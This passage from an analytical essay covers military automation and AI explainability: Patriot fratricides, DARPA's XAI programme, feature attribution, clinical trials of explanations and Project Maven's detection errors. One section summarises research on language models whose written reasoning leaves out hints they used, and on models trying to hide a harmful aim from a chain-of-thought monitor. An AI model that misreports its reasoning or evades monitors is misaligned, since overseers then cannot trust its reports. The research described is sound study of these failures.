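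Hawley had read documents from the classified inquiries, but he published this account 14 years after the event, and in 2007 he had written only that Patriot misclassified the jet. A CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database supports part of his later version. It describes how spurious ballistic missiles appeared on the screens of a Patriot battery that the reporter Robert Riggs was travelling with, and how operators wondered whether they were real. If Hawley is right about the order, the standby rule turned an ordinary instruction to get ready into an instruction to fire, a small example of Perrow's argument that a safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others.

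On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Two batteries that apply the same rules to the same object, or pick up the same interference, can both be wrong almost as often as a single battery is. If their errors were independent and each mislabeled one track in a thousand, both would mislabel the same track only once in a million.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

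Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) during the 30-day campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,500 friendly flights to each missile. The base rate is the share of real threats among everything a system examines. When it is very low, even an accurate alarm can be unreliable.

Suppose that Patriot raises an alarm for 99% of real missiles and, by mistake, for 0.1% of friendly flights. These rates are invented, since the true ones are not public. If *M* missiles and *S* friendly flights pass, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

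share of alarms that are real = *dM* / (*dM* + *fS*).

With the campaign's totals, *dM* is about 9 and *fS* is 41. So only 18% of the 50 alarms are real, although the system classifies 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. Perfect detection would barely help, since *dM* is already almost 9. Halving the false-alarm rate leaves 20 or 21 false alarms and raises the real share to 30%. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the system could raise only about one false alarm in the campaign.

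An operator who knew this would want to check each alarm before firing, but checking takes time. Suppose an extra check clears 90% of the friendly aircraft, but the delay lets through 5% of the missiles that Patriot would otherwise have engaged. Suppose also that the crew fires at every alarm it has not cleared. The table compares firing with and without the check in the 2003 campaign and in an imagined war with the same air traffic and 900 missiles.

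| Case | Missiles engaged | Missiles let through | Friendly aircraft fired at | Share of targets that are missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles, fire at once | 8.9 | 0.1 | 41 | 18% |
| 9 missiles, check first | 8.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 67% |
| 900 missiles, fire at once | 891 | 9 | 41 | 96% |
| 900 missiles, check first | 846 | 54 | 4 | 99.5% |

In both wars the check spares about 37 friendly aircraft. It lets through less than half an extra missile on average in the small war and 45 in the large one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the missiles carry and where they land, and in 2003 the coalition feared chemical warheads. Trusting the same software can therefore be sensible in one war and deadly in another. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, but that this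 protocol was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

The calculation is greatly simplified, since many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Board estimated that the 60 deployed batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could lead to losses. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriots were against friendly aircraft, far fewer than the 41 in the calculation. Either the false-alarm rate per flight was far below 0.1%, or crews rejected many false alarms, and nobody outside the Army can tell which without a count of the alarms.

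After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. This made firing very slow. Hawley thought ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries did not fire again, and luckily there were no more enemy missiles to stop, so the rule was never tested when its delay would have done harm.

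Some remedies add no delay. The Board recommended fixing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, which would reduce the number of friendly flights that a battery could mistake for missiles. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered every kind of failure. Tighter classification criteria would also help, at the risk of missing a weapon that Iraq was not known to have. For the Tornado at least, speed and safety conflicted partly because work had been left undone before the war.

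### When supervision adds nothing

The Board also recommended giving operators more control, but Hawley doubts that this will work by itself. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. A human check is useful only if the person is more likely to approve a correct label than a wrong one. A crew that approves every label gets the same result as the computers alone. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target.

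Hawley traces the problem to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers assumed operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. Information about the weakness did not reach the training courses. Crews practised fixed drills until they were good at them, and the Army routinely put inexperienced people in key control positions. An Army board of inquiry concluded the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

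The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is so hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a study of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that a designer who wants to remove the unreliable human still leaves that person the tasks nobody knows how to automate, including noticing that the machine has failed and taking over from it. Yet experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can no longer keep watch on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, and an emergency calls for more skill than an ordinary day.

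An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that knowledge and must act on very little information. A Patriot operator with a minute to judge a track is in the same position.

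Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person cannot verify an automated decision in real time by repeating it, because engineers automate decisions that a computer can make faster and with more factors taken into account. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, which requires independent information such as a flight plan or a call from another unit. The battery that shot down the Tornado had little of this information. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence, which is close to the Army board's later criticism of "rote drills".

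If monitoring is as hard as Bainbridge says, more training may not be enough. Hawley partly concedes this, writing that he is no longer sure what adequate training for supervising such a system would mean, and that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. Still, his claim that a system with an untrained crew is fully automated goes somewhat too far. The crew of Riggs's battery doubted the spurious missiles it saw, which suggests that some crews could tell correct labels from incorrect ones. We also can't infer from two shootdowns how often the human check succeeded.

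The Army later upgraded Patriot's software and tested a larger command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still too frequent in the test. But the unit had trained badly for it, so the result does not show how much the new design was at fault. By 2017 trainees were learning to question the system's labels and practising incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people on before they became expert.

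### The Army and the Navy compared

If crews and training matter this much, two services with similar equipment but different habits should get different results. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems have nearly the same automatic settings, but the Army made automatic engagement its default and taught crews to trust it. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might be malfunctioning and told trainees to send aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply.

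The comparison shows that doctrine is a choice, since the two services used similar machinery in different ways. It is much weaker evidence about which practice is safer. Aegis crews have also shot down aircraft by mistake, a civilian one from the Vincennes and a friendly one from the Gettysburg. Comparing death tolls would not show which practice is safer, because a ship's combat information centre has many more people than a Patriot van, the two systems face different traffic and threats, and nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each has tracked without incident.

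The Navy's preference for human judgement also has limits when time is short. The same 1991 manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if they could not get a correct IFF reply in time, which is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Investigators also found that the crew of the Gettysburg relied too much on the ship's technology despite the Navy's preference, so a service's doctrine may not describe how its crews behave under attack.

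A better comparison would keep the equipment the same, change only the training or the firing rule, and count the false alarms that crews caught as well as those they missed. It would also need a figure for how often people misidentify aircraft without much help from automation. In the 2003 campaign an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had targeted him, fired a missile at a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Neither 2026 case is evidence about automation unless investigators establish that automation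 played a part.

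## DARPA's programme to make complex models explain themselves

Investigators could read the rule that led a Patriot battery to mistake a Tornado jet for a missile, but a neural network has millions of parameters and contains no such rule. In May 2017 DARPA began a four-year programme, Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), to find other ways for people to understand such models.

### Why DARPA began, and what the teams built

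Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps that they could print on request for people to read. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that this was not enough, because users needed more than a summary of a program's inner workings and the programs were too brittle for real conditions. The methods that replaced them, including neural networks, performed much better but left no readable steps.

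David Gunning, who ran the programme, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory describe two military jobs it was meant to help with. An intelligence analyst has to decide which items to report from those that software has picked out of huge collections of video and images. Many of these items are false alarms. An operator of autonomous vehicles has to decide which missions they can handle. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set the goal that such users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust includes distrust when the system is wrong, so an explanation that only made users more confident would not meet this goal.

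Eleven teams tried three strategies. Some built models that a person could read from the start, such as lists of if-then rules. Others altered neural networks so that they learned features people have names for, or produced an explanation along with each answer. The third strategy, model induction, treats any model as a black box. Software varies the inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. This gives a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces after the model has given its output.

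Some of these methods examined the computation behind an answer more directly than others. Charles River Analytics experimented on the network, adding or removing a user-defined concept and measuring how the output changed. Gunning and Aha also describe an idea borrowed from image captioning, in which a second network learns to write explanations without identifying the features that the original network used, so its explanations could sound right but give the wrong cause.

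### How users judged the explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work by comparing people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none with a control group that used a standard system that could not explain itself. Researchers measured whether users were satisfied, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

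A good result on one of these measures did not guarantee a good result on another. In one study, radiologists checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung using a system that explained each answer by showing similar examples. Turek, the programme's second manager, reports in the 2021 presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* that the radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had learned how the model behaved, which helps with diagnosis only if they also know when the model is wrong.

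About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Turek's main findings are that users preferred systems that gave explanations, and that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also worsen performance. He adds that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. That would be the most valuable finding for a military user, but most participants were not soldiers or analysts, and the later trials with professionals give it less support.

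In their 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that they had found no universal method of explanation, because an engineer looking for a bug needs a different explanation from a commander or a regulator. They had dropped the plan to test every team on common problems, which makes it hard to rank the methods. A twelfth team, which studied the psychology of explanation, could not build a computational model of how explanations affect people. The managers were most confident that careful user studies were valuable, and they thought that reliable measures of a good explanation were still lacking.

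Researchers in the programme were also interested in systems that take advice. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, let people correct a self-driving car with written rules, and this raised users' trust much more than explanations alone had. Another team adapted the Army's after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened and why. People who followed it found more of an AI's reasoning flaws, and raised fewer false objections, than people who had the same software and explanations but not the procedure.

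### The chart of accuracy against explainability

DARPA's call for proposals included a chart, reproduced in many later articles, that showed learning performance falling as explainability rose. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was shown as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, as the most explainable and least accurate. Other methods lay between them.

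The chart was an illustration, not a plot of measurements. Its axes had no units, and Gunning and Aha call it "notional", though they thought the tension it showed was real. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the chart "fictional" and the trade-off a myth. She argues that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables in which each column represents something clear, such as a person's age. If she is right, people who give up interpretability for accuracy on such data often gain no accuracy.

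One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its maker keeps the formula secret. She reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest just as accurately. The longer form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

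Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. With the data held fixed, the algorithms differed in performance by 1% at most. By examining the models' results, her team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had been produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate final models were simple. DARPA's chart leaves out this way of improving accuracy because it treats the data as fixed.

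These examples come from one researcher's own fields, so they cannot show how often a simple model is good enough. But they make it reasonable to build the best readable model first and then measure how much a complex one improves on it. Air defence would be a good place to try this, since speed, altitude and heading are structured data. A readable model can still be brittle, however, as Patriot's classification rules were.

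Images and language are different. A photograph of a vehicle may contain a million pixels, and none of them means "vehicle" by itself. A model has to build useful features from combinations of pixels, and those features need not have names. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Wood and Rebera (2026) make a similar distinction in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, where they exclude certain small models, which can be transparent, and describe large language models as opaque in practice and in principle.

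DARPA's analyst worked with images and video, where Rudin's objection is weakest. Even there, the managers came to doubt that explanation must reduce accuracy. Guided Zoom, a technique from the Berkeley team, compares the parts of an image that support each likely answer with the evidence the network relied on in training, and corrects the answer if they do not match. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.9% in telling similar aircraft apart, and from 82.3% to 85.0% for birds. This shows that explanation methods can help engineers improve a network. The network was still opaque, so the result does not show that a readable model can reach the highest accuracy.

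### What feature attribution leaves out

Feature attribution, a common kind of post-hoc explanation, gives each input a number for its share in the output. One widely used version relies on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among the members of a team. The method starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Because the order can affect the result, the method averages these changes over every possible order.

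Suppose a coastguard's model checks each patch of sea for two signals, a ship's transponder broadcast and a radar echo. It outputs 1, for suspicious, when exactly one is present, and 0 otherwise. A broadcast without an echo may be a fake position, and an echo without a broadcast may be a hiding ship. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each signal is present half the time, independently of the other. The average output is then 0.5.

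Take an ordinary ship, with both signals present and an output of 0. If the method reveals the transponder first, the expected output stays at 0.5, because the radar echo is still equally likely to be there or not. Revealing the echo then brings the output down to 0. So the transponder gets 0 in this order and −0.5 in the reverse order, and its Shapley value is

½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.5)] = −0.25.

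The radar echo gets the same value. For empty water, with both signals absent, every step of the calculation gives the same numbers.

| Transponder | Radar echo | Likely situation | Output | Value for each signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Ordinary ship | 0 | −0.25 |
| Absent | Absent | Empty water | 0 | −0.25 |
| Present | Absent | Fake position | 1 | +0.25 |
| Absent | Present | Hidden ship | 1 | +0.25 |

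An ordinary ship and empty water are opposite inputs, but they get the same explanation. The two alerts also share an explanation, although a coastguard would send a patrol boat to find a hidden ship and might suspect electronic deception if the position were fake. The method has made no mistake and the values add up correctly, but they leave out the interaction between the signals, which is all that this model uses. The rule "suspicious when exactly one signal is present" is shorter than the table and lets an operator predict every output.

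Many real models are less extreme. If a model's score were 0.6 for a transponder plus 0.4 for an echo, the Shapley values would be +0.3 and +0.2 for an ordinary ship and −0.3 and −0.2 for empty water. These values would describe the model perfectly. Researchers can also calculate values for pairs of inputs, but thirty inputs form 435 pairs, more than an operator could read during an alert.

Attribution for images usually produces a heatmap, which colours the areas that affected the output most. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two heatmaps, one for the evidence that it is a husky and another for the evidence that it is a flute. They look almost the same. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not how the network used it.

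An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about their cause. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model that uses race could match the scores even if COMPAS did not use it. In a statement to the US Senate, Rudin called two popular attribution tools, LIME and SHAP, untrustworthy.

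She argues that explanations that are right 90% of the time cannot be trusted, because users do not know which 10% are wrong. This holds for a gunner with a minute to decide, who has no time to test an explanation. But it goes too far for engineers looking for faults, who can treat an explanation as a lead and test it on the model itself. A method with that error rate may still save them time.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

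The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can check people's answers. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 American states. Each received descriptions and X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, and rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. They assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was systematically biased. About half the clinicians also got explanations, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes as heatmaps laid over the X-rays.

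Without AI the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so a useful effect is possible, but even the largest benefit in that range would have undone less than two-thirds of the damage. This is much less encouraging than Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The results may differ because DARPA's teams tried many other kinds of explanation, and because a plausible wrong diagnosis is harder to spot than an obvious mistake.

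A smaller study found that explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also had explanatory heatmaps, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The review also covers a survey in which 97 clinicians rated another kind of heatmap as understandable and trustworthy. Such surveys cannot show whether the clinicians made better decisions.

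One reason for the gap may be that people read the explanation in place of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people planning hospital shifts with an AI's advice. When explanations were available, users looked at them more and at the shift plan less, although the plan was what they had to judge. Several participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, yet neither their confidence nor the number of suggestions they accepted changed significantly. The researchers attribute this to a display that was not clear and concise enough. They may be right, but a clearer display might draw even more attention away from the plan.

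This finding weakens a proposal to record which explanations security analysts view. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of tools for cybersecurity analysts, found that the style of an explanation affected accuracy, workload and how well trust matched the system's reliability. It sensibly recommends explanations that make analysts hesitate when they should. It also recommends recording which explanations an analyst viewed before approving an action, as evidence of due diligence. If explanations can take the place of checking, such a record would prove only that the analyst opened the explanation, not that the analyst checked anything.

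The most direct military evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a close replica of an AI system for choosing targets. According to the summary in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, participants were reluctant to follow the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike risked many civilian casualties. Adding explanations reduced their reluctance and, in the researchers' view, made them evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

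Whether that is an improvement depends on which recommendations they became willing to accept. Suppose an operator and an AI disagree about 100 possible targets, and the AI is right about 60 of them. Without explanations, the operator follows the AI in 30 of those 60 cases and in 10 of the other 40, and makes 60 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the operator follows the AI in 48 of the 60 and 28 of the 40. A survey would show a large gain in trust, because the operator now follows the AI 76 times instead of 40, but the number of correct decisions is still 60.

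Researchers can avoid this confusion by counting the two kinds of disagreement separately. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns cyberattacks on drones, records each operator's decision before and after they see the AI's explanation, then measures how often operators rightly switch to the AI's answer and how often they rightly keep their own. In the invented example, the explanations raise the first rate from 50% to 80% but cut the second from 75% to 30%. This method is harder to use in war because it requires knowing which targets were correct, and armed forces often find that out late or never.

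### Language models and their stated reasons

Language models can explain an answer in plain sentences, and many now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning resembles the readable steps of the early AI programs, except that in those programs the printed steps were the computation. A language model's written steps can influence its answer, but so can anything else in the prompt or in what it has learned, whether or not it appears in those steps.

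*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a known influence on its answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so detail in a rationale is not evidence that it is faithful.

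Those percentages are for two models from early 2025, and the test was demanding because a model could use a hint without mentioning it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, argue that written reasoning reveals more when a model cannot do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, they found that models needed considerable help, such as strategies written by people, to hide a harmful aim from a monitor that read their reasoning. An analyst should therefore give more weight to the working in a long calculation than to two sentences about why a building is probably a weapons store.

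Researchers can also study the network itself rather than its text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They approximated parts of the network with a more readable substitute and traced which internal features led to an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

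The team also tested its account by changing the model's internal features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a heatmap or a written rationale. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours, which might be acceptable in an accident inquiry but would be too slow for an operations room.

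Wood and Rebera say that neither users nor developers have a reliable way to see how a system of this kind gets from a prompt to an output. That is a fair description of everyday use in 2026. They also make the stronger claim that such systems are opaque in principle, partly because no person oversaw what the model learned. But that does not make what it learned permanently unreadable, since anyone who holds the model can keep experimenting with it, as the Dallas example shows.

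### Handlers and working animals

Users who cannot see inside a system may still learn how it behaves. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers treat opaque systems roughly as a handler treats a military dog. Armies trust dogs in combat, though nobody can read a dog's mind, because handlers know from long experience when a dog is likely to misbehave. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency, observing that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals act as they do.

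Under the proposal, future handlers would take part in a system's training, learn what data it uses and deliberately try to make it fail. In the field they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and they would answer for the result. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but he warns that they could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuition. He thinks only experiments with real teams can settle this.

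Wood also describes where the comparison fails. A dog's mistake affects one place, whereas a fault in networked software can appear in many weapons at once. Dogs fail through fear or excitement, while an AI system may fail because of bad data or enemy interference, so handlers would need to watch for different signs. Soldiers may also grow too attached to machines they are supposed to be willing to lose. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot.

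Finding those signs may be the hardest part. A frightened dog changes its posture, but an image model can give a high score to a wrong answer, and a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Familiarity also takes time to build, and Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. A handler's feel for the old version could then be out of date too.

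Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups the same model, letting only one group, the handlers, help train it, and asking both to predict its errors in unfamiliar conditions. If the handlers did no better, their confidence would be dangerous, because Wood wants armed forces to rely on handlers' "gut feelings" when there is no time to check. If they did better, an army would have to keep them with one system long enough to use what they had learned, which the US Army failed to do with its Patriot crews.

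## Project Maven's image recognition and its failures outside familiar conditions

Intelligence analysts sorting through drone video were among the users DARPA hoped to help with explanations. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find objects in that video automatically, because its drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who looked at a screen all day and still missed much of what it showed.

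### From a white dot to a targeting platform

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, conceived Project Maven and ran it until late 2021. To win approval, a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the resulting demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a certain object came into view (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

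Maven's first algorithms reached American forces in Somalia and the Middle East in December 2017. Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the next year, trees as people and rocks as buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. After a contractor worked with the troops in Somalia, they found that the software sometimes helped. During one live raid, it marked a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, Kraus writes, more than half of its detections were wrong.

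Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a much better figure for the same period, about 80% accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Both accounts could be true, since the terrain, the drones and the definition of accuracy may all have differed. But the 80% figure alone would mislead readers about how well the system worked for troops in Somalia.

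Cukor knew the software was unreliable. Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor pushed minimally tested systems into live wars because he thought this was the only way to improve them and teach troops to trust them. He had a point about data, because developers cannot collect footage of a war before it starts. But the policy also exposed people under the drones to the risk of early errors. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

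Google supplied some of the early algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir became the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. People often call both the programme and the platform "Maven", but CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme, which includes the image recognition, from the platform, which displays the results. The platform shows a yellow box around each object the software has found.

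### Boxes, scores and thresholds

An object detector is software that draws boxes around objects in an image and names them. To train one, people first draw boxes by hand on frames of drone video and label each one "person", "vehicle" or "building". A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. During training, the neural network produces its own boxes and labels for each frame, and a formula measures how far these are from the human ones. The training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times.

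Engineers usually count a detection as correct if the label is right and the predicted box overlaps the correct box enough. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5. If both boxes are 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted one is three pixels too far to the left, they share 70 of the 130 pixels they cover, which gives 0.54 and passes. If it is four pixels off, they share 60 of 140, or 0.43, and the detection counts as an error.

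Each box also has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ideally, nine out of ten boxes with a score of 0.9 would be correct. Engineers can check this only on labelled images, so it may not hold for other kinds of images. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time while its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted in Air Force Times, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

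An image recognition network can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training images, partly because of how these scores are usually calculated. The network computes a raw number for each label it has learned, and a formula converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1. In one common version, raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "background" give "tank" a score of 0.94. Because the formula only compares the labels with one another, a label can score high even if it fits the object badly, as long as the others fit worse.

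Users do not see every box, because the software hides those with scores below a chosen threshold. Suppose a drone films an area that contains 200 vehicles. These invented figures show what three thresholds might produce:

| Threshold | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False detections | Share of detections that are vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 20 | 180 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 150 | 50 | 38 | 80% |
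| 0.9 | 80 | 120 | 4 | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 finds 100 more vehicles but adds 176 false detections. No threshold makes both missed vehicles and false detections rare, and only a better model or clearer images could do that.

The right threshold depends on how the detections are used. An analyst looking for civilians near a target would want a low one, because a false detection only leads to a second look, while a missed person may die. If software proposes targets, a false detection could be the error that kills someone. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a decision about who bears the risk, even if an engineer treats it as a technical setting.

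False detections also add up over large areas. *Point, click, destroy* reports that, long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 50 square kilometres would yield 500. Where real targets are rare, most detections would be wrong, for the same reason that most Patriot alarms could be.

### What the 60% figure measured

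The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Air Force Times* gives them as roughly 60% for Maven "overall", 84% for human analysts, and under 30% for Maven in bad weather or poor visibility. According to a 2024 news report carried by Nordot, the test was whether soldiers and the software could correctly identify a tank in various kinds of imagery, and the lowest figure was for snow. The figures therefore do not measure how often Maven recognised anything else, such as a person or a civilian car.

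They also leave out the false detections. In the invented table, a threshold of 0.3 finds 90% of the vehicles, but only 50% of the detections are vehicles. Someone could call either number the software's accuracy. If 60% was the share of tanks that Maven identified, a lower threshold might have raised that share but also caused the software to label more rocks as tanks. Without the threshold and the number of false detections, the comparison with soldiers is incomplete.

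A less accurate detector can still be very useful for searching if it is faster than people. Suppose 1,000 images each show one tank, and soldiers have time to examine only 100. At 84% accuracy, they find 84 tanks. Maven could scan all 1,000 images and find 600 tanks, or 300 in snow, and soldiers could then check its detections. Such a detector is much less useful for ruling something out, since a map without detections after a snowfall is weak evidence that no tanks are there. The crew of the Gettysburg had a similar problem when they took the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile.

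These figures describe software that is now more than two years old. CSIS reports that by all accounts the platform has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no new score for identifying tanks. Manson's evidence is mixed. She told Bateman in March 2026 that target recognition installed on drones had not succeeded. Algorithms trained on a huge amount of data from the Pacific could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers, and the team demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. Fitting the algorithms to many kinds of drone proved very difficult, partly because the algorithms arrived late and some manufacturers preferred their own.

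### Snow, jungle and camouflage

A detector can use any pattern that separates labelled objects from the rest of its training images, including patterns in the background. If most people in the footage stand on pale, dusty ground, the contrast between dark figures and the ground helps it detect them. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

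When Maven had trouble in Ukraine, its staff gathered more satellite images, and contractors retrained the algorithms overnight on pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The staff then began to find targets they could pass to the Ukrainians. In 2021 and 2022, the project cut its more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The retraining supports Lindsay's view that automated forces need more skilled staff, because the detector's performance depended on people who could notice a failure, collect examples and release a new version within days.

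That remedy requires examples, which organisations sometimes delete. When the project tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy wiped its patrol aircraft's hard drives after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually supplied the data.

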